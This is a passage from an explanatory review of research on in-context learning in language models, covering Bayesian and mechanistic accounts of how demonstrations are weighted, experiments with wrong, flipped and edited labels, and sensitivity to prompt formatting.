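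To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues needed behaviours that a model rarely shows at first but picks up from demonstrations. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the model would say a certain statement. Each demonstration paired a question with the answer a particular persona would give. Three of the personas had psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic traits, and the other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Earlier research on many-shot attacks had used the sets for the first three personas. In each set, the persona would answer "yes" to half the questions, so a model could not match the persona by always agreeing. The prompts contained 0 to 128 demonstrations, and the researchers drew 100 random sequences for each condition. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024.

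They also used activation steering, which changes the model's activations directly by adding a vector that represents the difference between the persona's answers and the opposite ones. In the formula, steering acts like a change in the prior, adding $a \cdot m$ to the log-odds, where $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ is a constant. In the date example, steering worth 3 units would move the halfway point from 36 to 9, the same as doubling the evidence.

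The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the results for some steering strengths, then used them to predict the results for the others. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 (0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B). Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona.

This is impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but it is weaker evidence about individual demonstrations. The formula treats them all as equally informative, and it fits averages over many prompts better than single prompts. The researchers also chose question sets that would show the whole curve within 128 demonstrations. And a good fit does not show that the network calculates likelihood ratios, since other processes could produce the same S-shaped curve.

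The assumption of equal evidence fails outside such uniform lists. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate how happy or sad the story was. The ratings dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. The paper keeps the Bayesian interpretation but concludes that the evidence in free text varies too much from passage to passage to model directly.

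### Identifying and ambiguous demonstrations

Under the Bayesian account, demonstrations that fit only one plausible rule should help more than ones that fit several, even if all are correct. Tong and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion weights. In one task, the model had to name the sport associated with a country. The identifying demonstrations used a distinctive national or traditional sport, while the ambiguous ones used a sport that was connected to the country but fitted several possible rules. A second task, with demonstrations built the same way, asked for the person associated with a company. The table gives the accuracy with eight demonstrations.

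| Task | Demonstrations | Qwen 30B (%) | Qwen 235B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sport | Ambiguous | 16.4 | 20.2 |
| Sport | Identifying | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Person | Ambiguous | 82.0 | 64.8 |
| Person | Identifying | 99.0 | 84.5 |

The differences are large, and they generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose from two to four and eight. Changing the demonstrations affected the sport task far more than switching from the smaller model to the larger one. However, a list of distinctive national sports both narrows down the rule and shows the model what kind of answer to give, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

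Tong and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that does not use Bayes' rule:

$$\ell(z) \leq O(\kappa^{L^2}) \, \sup_{z' \in D_0} \ell(z')$$

The error on a new prompt $z$ is at most the worst error on the pretraining prompts, $D_0$, multiplied by a factor. This factor grows with $\kappa > 1$, which measures how far $z$ is from the pretraining prompts, and with $L$, which measures how sharply the error can change along a path between them. Ambiguous demonstrations should make $L$ large, because replacing one line can change the most plausible task and therefore the answer. The country and company experiments compared accuracy without measuring $L$, so they support the direction of this prediction but not the bound.

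A model can also fail to find a rule even when the demonstrations fit no other. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave 100 or 200 labelled items to four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each item had seven or eight attributes, such as size, each rated low, medium or high, and the label depended on at most three or four of them. The researchers checked that only one rule of the permitted kind could explain the labels, so an ideal Bayesian learner that considered only rules of that kind would have made no mistakes. The models' accuracy on new items ranged from 67% to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

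When Liu and colleagues asked the models to write down the rule and then applied it to the same items, accuracy was 50% to 63%, lower than that of the models' own predictions. On average, the models named about seven attributes as relevant, which was nearly all of them. Whatever they extracted from the demonstrations was good enough for many of the predictions, but they could not put it into words, so "the model infers the task" is a risky summary of in-context learning. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on both kinds of question raised its accuracy on new items to 98% and the share of rules it stated correctly from 0% to 97%, so its earlier failures were not due to its size.

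### Departures from Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner should also obey some constraints that are easy to check. If the order of the data carries no information, its predictions should not depend on that order. Nor should they change, on average, when the learner makes up extra data for itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain this second requirement with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. One can ask a model directly about the next patient. Or one can first let it generate results for some of the missing patients, add these to the prompt, ask the question, and average the answers over many repetitions. The generated results contain no new information about the drug, so the two methods should agree. In symbols, for any $k$,

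$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n)$$

This is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it in three experiments with simple artificial data, on models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The property held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

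They are right about the strict claim, at least for models of that generation. Order alone is a problem for it, since accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four demonstrations even in the small models that Xie and colleagues built to support the theory. But the belief dynamics formula can work as an approximation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues averaged over many random sequences, which evens out most effects of order, so their data could look Bayesian even if no single prompt's results did.

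### How demonstrations combine inside the network

Probabilities describe what a model does with its demonstrations, and function vectors partly explain how it does it. Just before the model answers, certain parts of the network produce a function vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that represents the task shown by the demonstrations. When researchers copy this vector into a run without demonstrations, the model still tends to perform the task. For example, given a function vector for naming capitals and the prompt "Spain", the model would answer "Madrid".

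The parts that produce the vector are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each earlier token, a head computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For the current token it computes a query $q$. Leaving out a scaling factor, its output is

$$\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

The values are the information the head copies, and the match between query and key determines how much of each value it copies. The weights $a_i$ add up to one. If five tokens have equal scores, each gets 20% of the weight. If one token's score rises by 1, that token gets about 40% and the other four drop to about 15% each.

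Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how the function vector depends on the individual demonstrations. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2b, a small open model with about 2 billion weights, on tasks with short answers such as naming capitals. To find the contribution of one demonstration, they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to any of the others and recorded the resulting vector, $v_i$. They then tried to rebuild the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

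$$v_{FV} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The average cosine similarity between the rebuilt vector and the real one was at least 0.925, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When the researchers put the rebuilt vector into prompts without demonstrations, it recovered most of the real one's effect. The researchers fitted one weight $w_i$ for each position across a batch of prompts, so the weights measure how much the third demonstration, for example, usually contributes. They don't measure the effect of a particular demonstration's content.

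To see how content affects weight, the researchers looked at the attention weights. In ordinary prompts these depended mostly on position, with later demonstrations getting more. The researchers then made prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. In a task of turning verbs into the past tense, for example, "cut → cut" would be ambiguous because it also fits the rule "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the past tense. In these prompts, the heads gave more weight to the unambiguous demonstrations.

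This preference became stronger when the model could compare the demonstrations with each other. In the lower layers of the network, each demonstration takes in information from the ones before it. Wang and colleagues prevented this exchange by blocking attention between demonstrations. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them identifying, those three received 61% of the attention with the exchange and 32% without it, close to an equal share of 30%. In ordinary prompts, where no demonstration was more informative than the rest, the exchange made the weights more even and moved some attention back to earlier demonstrations.

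Attention weights alone don't prove that the shift matters, so the researchers intervened on the network in several ways. They first kept the query fixed and replaced the ambiguous demonstrations' keys with keys from identifying demonstrations in other prompts. The preference disappeared, and position again explained most of the weights. Giving identifying demonstrations the keys of ambiguous ones had a similar effect. A demonstration's key therefore indicates how informative the demonstration is.

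Next they tested whether the shift in attention improves the function vector. They ran the model with and without the exchange between demonstrations, and combined queries and keys from one run with values from the other. They measured the function vector's accuracy for each of the four combinations, then used Shapley values to estimate how much of the gain from the exchange came from the queries and keys together, and how much from the values. The queries and keys usually made a positive contribution, and a larger one than the values did. The change in values sometimes made the function vector worse. In these tasks, comparing demonstrations helped the model mainly by changing how much weight each one got, and less by changing what each one contributed.

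The weighted sum looks a lot like the Bayesian sum of log-likelihood ratios, and both give more weight to demonstrations that identify the task. But the Bayesian sum adds up evidence and grows with every informative demonstration, while the weighted sum uses attention weights that always add up to one, so a new demonstration takes some of its weight from tokens already in the prompt. Nobody has yet shown that the vectors encode likelihood ratios.

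### Which parts of a demonstration the model uses

The heads don't attend equally to all the tokens in a demonstration. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) sorted the tokens of each demonstration into content words, stopwords such as punctuation and conjunctions, and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:". They let the model process the whole prompt, then blocked the test question from attending to one type of token, always leaving the labels visible. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average over six classification tasks, with four demonstrations in each prompt.

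| Model | Content words hidden | Template tokens hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3 | 33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama 33B | 1.5 | 32.7 |

Hiding the text of the articles and reviews from the question made almost no difference, while hiding a few repeated markers ruined performance on some tasks. The content still matters, because accuracy was 5 to 18 points lower when Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the prompt than when they only hid them from the question. The template tokens and stopwords probably collect information from the content words before them, which the model then uses when it processes the question. This agrees with the findings on function vectors, where the model also gathers information within each demonstration before the heads combine the demonstrations.

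A newer model depends much less on the template tokens. On three of the tasks, Llama 2 7B averages 77% with the content words hidden and 25% with the template tokens hidden. Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, averages 86% and 81%. So the heavy dependence may be a feature of older models, though one newer model is not enough to tell.

### Gradient descent and kernel regression

The main rivals of the Bayesian account come from simpler mathematical problems. One proposes that a network's layers carry out a kind of training on the demonstrations, within the activations and without changing any weights. Suppose each demonstration is a list of numbers $x_i$ with the answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and the task is to find the unknown $w$. Start from $w = 0$ and measure the error as $\frac{1}{2} \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2$. The gradient at that point is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of gradient descent with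 learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new question $x_{n+1}$ is then

$$\hat{y}_{n+1} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, (x_i \cdot x_{n+1})$$

An attention head can compute exactly this, using $x_i$ as the keys, $y_i$ as the values and $x_{n+1}$ as the query, if it skips the step that makes the weights add up to one. Wang and colleagues note that the rule is the best possible solution to the problem for a single layer of this simplified attention. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to a version of gradient descent that rescales its steps.

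Kernel regression predicts by averaging the known answers, with more weight on the demonstrations whose inputs are most similar to the question:

$$\hat{y}_{n+1} = \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, x_{n+1}) \, y_i}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_{n+1})}$$

$K$ measures similarity. If $K$ is the exponential of a dot product, the weighted average has the same form as ordinary attention. Averaging suits tasks in which a few labels recur, such as classifying film reviews. It works less well for the city prompt, because no average of "Tokyo" and "Paris" gives "Washington", unless the model averages some internal representation of the task.

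In their simplest forms, the three accounts give different reasons for a demonstration's weight.

| Account | What gives a demonstration more weight | Does the weight depend on the question? | Does order matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian inference | It is much more probable under one task than under the others | Only if the question itself helps to reveal the task | No |
| One step of gradient descent | Its answer is large and its input matches the question | Yes | No |
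| Kernel regression | Its input is similar to the question | Yes | No |

All three are wrong about order, at least for the models researchers have tested. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compares what happens when eight demonstrations from a set of news articles are reordered in LLaMA-7B's prompt and when they are reordered in its training data for gradient descent. Reordering them in the prompt changed the model's probabilities much more, whichever of three common variants of gradient descent was used. This counts against the idea that a prompt works like ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out that the network runs gradient descent on some smaller problem inside its activations.

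The role of the question is more useful for telling the accounts apart. Wang and colleagues replaced either the question or all the demonstrations in a prompt, computed the last token's query from the altered prompt, and put that query into the original run. For most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the question reduced the total attention to the demonstrations but had less effect on which of them received it. Replacing the demonstrations moved attention from the identifying ones to the ambiguous ones. These results fit the Bayesian account better than the other two, under which similarity to the question should have decided the weights. In tasks about capital letters, however, the question mattered more.

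None of the three accounts is established for large language models. The proofs about gradient descent mostly concern networks with simplified attention, or only one layer, that solve artificial regression problems. On such problems, the accounts sometimes make the same predictions. If the unknown $w$ and the noise in the answers both follow a normal distribution, the Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridge regression, a standard method that can be computed by gradient descent or written as a sum weighted by similarity. The evidence from inside language models comes mostly from small models and from tasks with very short answers. A more direct test would give a large model prompts in which the demonstration closest to the question is ambiguous and a very different one identifies the rule, then measure which of the two has more influence on the answer.

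## Do the answers in the examples have to be correct?

Wrong labels should do little harm if a model only uses the examples to recognise a task it already knows, because the inputs and the list of possible labels are usually enough to identify it. They should ruin the model's answers if it learns the task from the examples. Researchers have found clear cases of both.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested random labels on 26 datasets, 16 of classification questions and 10 of multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. On average, random labels lowered scores by 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The researchers used six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, but tested the two largest on only six of the datasets. They scored each model in two ways, so they refer to 12 models. Direct scoring compares the probability of each label given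 the input, as in the film prompt. Channel scoring compares the probability of the input given each label.

When there are two labels to choose from, half of the random labels will be correct by chance. So Min and colleagues also tested nine of the datasets with every label wrong, and calculated how much of the demonstrations' benefit remained. (If a model scores 40 with no demonstrations, 60 with correct ones and 58 with wrong ones, it keeps 90% of the benefit.) MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training in using demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10%, but was still better than with no demonstrations.

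Something other than correct answers must have been helping, so the researchers changed one part of the demonstrations at a time to find it. In one of their datasets, which uses sentences from financial news, "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price" is labelled "neutral". When they replaced inputs like this one with random text from an unrelated collection, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method. When they replaced the labels with random English words, such as "wave", it fell by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, but by at most 2 with channel scoring, where the model never has to produce a label. Demonstrations with all the labels or all the inputs deleted were about as useful as no demonstrations.

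So the labels matter even when they are wrong, because they show the model which answers are possible. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. In one task, the model reads a description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and has to answer "dog" or "cat". Liu labelled all eight demonstrations "cat" and then asked about dogs. Six open models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, none of them instruction-tuned, got at most 12% right. Some of these models scored close to chance even with balanced labels, so the result is most convincing for Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% with balanced labels to 0%. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog", its score rose to 42%.

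Eight identical labels also fit the task "always answer cat", so the models' behaviour was not unreasonable. But Liu got a similar result with a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". Four models assigned 42 to 67% of their probability to the nonsense words in the prompt and less than 0.2% to "dog".

### When wrong labels do harm

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied to Min and colleagues that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points depending on whether the labels in the demonstrations were all correct or all wrong.

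They proposed two measures. Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's accuracy $y$ against the percentage $s$ of correct labels:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ averaged as much as 0.309 over 17 classification datasets. At that rate, changing the labels from all correct to all wrong lowers the score by about 31 points, and replacing correct labels with random ones in a two-label task lowers it by about 15. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for the hate-speech data.

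The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is the share of the demonstrations' benefit that disappears when the labels become random:

$$GLER = \frac{y_{correct} - y_{random}}{y_{correct} - y_{none}}$$

Suppose a model scores 50 with no demonstrations, 80 with correct labels and 74 with random ones. Random labels lose 6 of the 30 points gained with correct labels, so the ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. If the score with random labels were 50, the ratio would be 1. Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to values between 0 and 1.

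Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. Yoo and colleagues mostly used direct scoring, and found that channel scoring and more detailed task descriptions in the prompt each made models less sensitive to wrong labels. They also found that sensitivity was low on tasks the models could barely do even with correct labels, since there was little accuracy to lose. An average that includes many such tasks will understate how much correct labels matter.

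Most posts in the hate-speech dataset have the same label, so making every label wrong also changes how often each label appears. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with balanced demonstrations on several unbalanced datasets. Average sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and 0.308 for GPT-J.

### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels follow a rule. Every favourable review gets "negative" and every unfavourable one gets "positive", so a model could learn to give reversed answers. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using six two-label tasks, including film reviews, with 16 demonstrations for each label. They flipped a growing share of the labels and scored the answers against the true ones, so accuracy below 50% means the model has started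 to follow the reversed rule.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. (Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%.) One of Google's PaLM models fell to 31%. Small models' accuracy dropped only slightly, and even the largest GPT-3 model never fell clearly below chance. The bigger models presumably had stronger expectations about what "positive" means, but they were also better at overriding them. Shi, Wei and colleagues repeated the test on other models in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) and again found that flipped labels affected the larger ones more.

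Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following flipped labels. The tuned versions never scored below chance, even when every label was flipped, although they learned meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than the originals did. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) proposes fine-tuning the model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. This restored much of the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training data contained no flipped labels.

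However, size alone does not determine whether a model learns flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights learned them to some extent on tasks such as detecting hate speech. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, partly because their "semantic override rate" was zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

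The accuracies in the same study are more informative. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. A single flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. Eight flipped demonstrations reduced the model to roughly chance accuracy but did not make it adopt the reversed rule, though it may have needed more of them. Bigelow and colleagues also flipped the labels on sentences from financial news. Their model eventually followed the flipped labels, but only after many more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona. Their belief dynamics formula predicted the results well here too, with a correlation of 0.96.

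More demonstrations may not be enough to remove a label's old meaning completely. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models including Llama 2 70B learned flipped labels better than chance, but more slowly than arbitrary ones. The models' predictions with flipped labels also levelled off and stayed much less certain than with normal labels, even in the longest prompts. Fine-tuning seems to work better in such cases. In a task from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model has to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Fine-tuned models did much better on this task than models that were only prompted, which did badly.

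### Recognising a task and learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains most of these disagreements by separating two abilities. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the set of labels to identify a familiar task, then relies on what it learned in training. It doesn't need the examples to show which label goes with which input. In task learning, the model learns a new rule from the input-label pairs. Ordinary prompts allow both, so the researchers made prompts that allow only one.

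| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | Correct | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Drawn at random from the normal labels | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols in place of the normal labels, with no description of the task | Learning only |

In the abstract condition, "0" might stand for "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next, so the model could not rely on any earlier association. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy with random labels was better than guessing even in the smallest models, and it hardly rose with model size or more demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both, from mostly below the random-label accuracy in small models to well above it in the largest models with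 32 demonstrations.

Most of Min and colleagues' models were small, their prompts had 16 demonstrations, and their tasks were familiar, such as judging sentiment. The models only had to recognise the task, so the pairing of inputs and labels hardly mattered. The pairing matters more with larger models, which learn more from it, and on tasks that a model can't do well from its training alone. When the labels are flipped, a model that relies on recognising the task gives the normal answer, while one that learns from the pairing gives the reversed answer, so accuracy shows which tendency is stronger. In the previous section's Bayesian terms, the reversed rule has a very low prior, so the model needs a lot of evidence to adopt it.

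Suppose a company sorts its emails into categories called A, B and C. The model didn't learn in training what these letters mean to the company, so a mislabelled email removes information that the model can't get anywhere else, and may add false information. A mislabelled film review does less harm, because the model learned what "positive" means in training.

The two abilities overlap. As Pan and colleagues point out, a model that learns to write "0" for unfavourable reviews may have recognised a familiar task and learned only a new name for the answer. Models in their abstract condition also did better at sentiment than at the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

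### Wrong answers and stronger models

Few studies have tested the strongest recent models on examples with wrong answers. The broadest is *MIR-Bench* (2025), which covers 15 models from 2024, including o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of an unknown function taken from simple programming problems, and the model must give the output for a new input. The prompts contain 64, 256 or 1,024 examples, with between 1/64 and 3/4 of the outputs wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than 1/8 were wrong, and it remained fairly good even at 3/4. Telling the models that some examples were wrong, or exactly how many, generally made little difference.

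Unlike the film reviews, these examples contain information that the model needs, so one might expect errors to do more harm. One possible reason they don't is that the correct outputs all fit one function, while the wrong ones share no rule. If so, even a minority of correct examples can identify the function. Flipped labels are much more disruptive because they all follow the same wrong rule.

Errors in worked solutions can also add up. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), 40 demonstrations with false reasoning roughly halved accuracy on date questions and school mathematics problems. Accuracy on a coin-flip task, which has only two possible answers, stayed fairly stable.

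### Correct demonstrations that do harm

The opposite experiment is to keep every answer correct and change only the inputs. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, did this with film reviews. They began with reviews such as this one:

```
I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful.
Label: positive
```

They then changed the meaning with a small edit, and changed the label to match:

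```
I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful.
Label: negative
```

Both demonstrations are correct, but in the edited one the word "wonderful" comes shortly before the label "negative". If every demonstration is like the edited one, at least two rules fit them all. One is to judge the whole sentence, including the negation. The other is to give the opposite of whatever the sentiment words suggest. For the question "I can say this is a beautiful place", the first rule gives "positive" and the second gives "negative".

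The prompts had 32 demonstrations and an instruction to classify sentiment. Qiu and colleagues replaced between none and all of the demonstrations with edited ones, tested the models on unedited reviews, and averaged the results over 100 random draws. As a control, they replaced the reviews with irrelevant facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | No demonstrations | Ordinary reviews | All 32 edited | All 32 irrelevant |
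| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse with 32 correct demonstrations than with none. The control suggests that the edited reviews did more than make the task harder to recognise, because irrelevant sentences made it at least as hard to recognise but reduced accuracy far less. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, from 2026, barely changed.

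Llama-3.1-8B still scored 90.9% with 24 of the 32 reviews edited, but only 66.0% with all 32 edited. This makes sense if the edited reviews fit two different rules. An ordinary review such as "show us a good time", labelled "positive", fits only the rule of judging the whole sentence, so a few of these can be enough to indicate the right rule. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they also suspect that the models learned to reverse the sentiment.

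Edited demonstrations often helped when the questions had the same form. On edited test reviews, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.6% with no demonstrations, 62.6% with ordinary ones and 85.6% with edited ones. Qwen2.5-32B went from 37.3% with ordinary demonstrations to 99.2% with edited ones. So ordinary correct reviews can do harm too, by making the model less sensitive to negation. Two of the smallest models, Gemma-4 2B and Qwen3.5-2B, did even worse on edited questions when the demonstrations were edited.

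Qiu and colleagues describe this with a quantity $m$, the share of the model's total weight on the demonstrations that goes to the edited ones. Removing an edited demonstration with weight $w$ changes that share to

$$m' = \frac{m - w}{1 - w}$$

If 24 of 32 demonstrations are edited and all have equal weight, $m$ is 0.75, and removing an edited one lowers it to about 0.742. The removed demonstration had negative utility if this smaller share leads to fewer errors on the questions of interest, and positive utility if it leads to more. The same correct demonstration can therefore have negative utility for ordinary reviews and positive utility for edited ones.

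The effects were smaller on reasoning tasks. For logic problems, the researchers added distracting facts to the eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, without changing the reasoning or the answers. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 75.0% to 69.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. Gemma-4 31B lost 1.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.5. For mathematical word problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. On the complex problems, Llama-2-7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions did not get worse. Larger models were not always less affected, since on the simple problems the 7B and 70B versions lost accuracy and the 13B version did not.

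The film test asked each model for a single token, and the Qwen3.5 models ran with their reasoning mode turned off. The results therefore don't show whether a small model could avoid the mistake by reasoning before it answers. Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from misleading examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang and colleagues found that correct solutions to questions that only looked similar misled the reasoning models they tested.

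### Where the edited demonstrations stand

The share $m$ equals the fraction of edited demonstrations only if the model weights all positions equally. To test whether it does, Qiu and colleagues moved the edited film reviews around the prompt while keeping their number fixed. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews with 24 of the 32 demonstrations edited.

| Model | Random positions | First 24 | Middle 24 | Last 24 |
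| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 88.2 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9 | 83.4 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.0 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The worst position for the edited reviews depended on the model. Llama-2-7B did worst when 16 or 28 edited reviews came last, closest to the question. Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first, whether there were 16, 24 or 28 of them, and so did Qwen2.5-3B with 16 or 24. Putting the ordinary reviews last would have raised Llama-2-7B's score a little but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by almost 14 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that small models are especially sensitive to recent demonstrations, but their results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B don't support this as a general rule.

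## How much depends on the way an example is presented?

Changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can matter just as much as the changes Qiu and colleagues made to the meaning of their film reviews. A model might answer differently if someone wrote "REVIEW" instead of "Review" in the film prompt, left out the colons, or put semicolons between the demonstrations, even though a human reader would give the same answers.

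### Separators, capital letters and spacing

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of such changes in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and varied only the separators, the spacing, the capitalisation of words such as "Passage" and "Answer", and the numbering of options. The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and six models: LLaMA-2 in three sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5.

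With only ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not eliminate these gaps. In a search of 320 formats, the largest gap was 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56.2 for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's median gap was only 6.4.

A small change in format could greatly affect accuracy. In a task about types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another task, replacing capital letters with lowercase ones raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%. But Sclar and colleagues found no format that was good in general, since the ones that suited one model often didn't suit another. They also couldn't improve a format step by step. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved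 in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected if the three accuracies came in random order.

OpenAI's next models were also sensitive to format, but they differed in whether they did better with JSON, a format for structured data, or Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists. According to *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024), GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. One version of GPT-4 scored highest with Markdown (81.2%) and lowest with JSON (73.9%).

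In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between demonstrations. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst characters on MMLU and two other sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
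| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The size of the effect depends on the task as well as the model. Part of the problem may be that the models failed to separate one demonstration from the next. When the researchers added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. The separator also had a large effect when the model had to learn the labels from the demonstrations. In a task that labelled bank customers' questions with codes such as "class_00", Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could range from 20% to 80% depending on whether the separator was a space or a line break.

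### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

A format can lower a model's score in two ways. The model may get the question wrong, or it may give the right answer in a form that the scoring software does not recognise. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the accuracy with format $f$ is

$$A_f = P_f \times C_f$$

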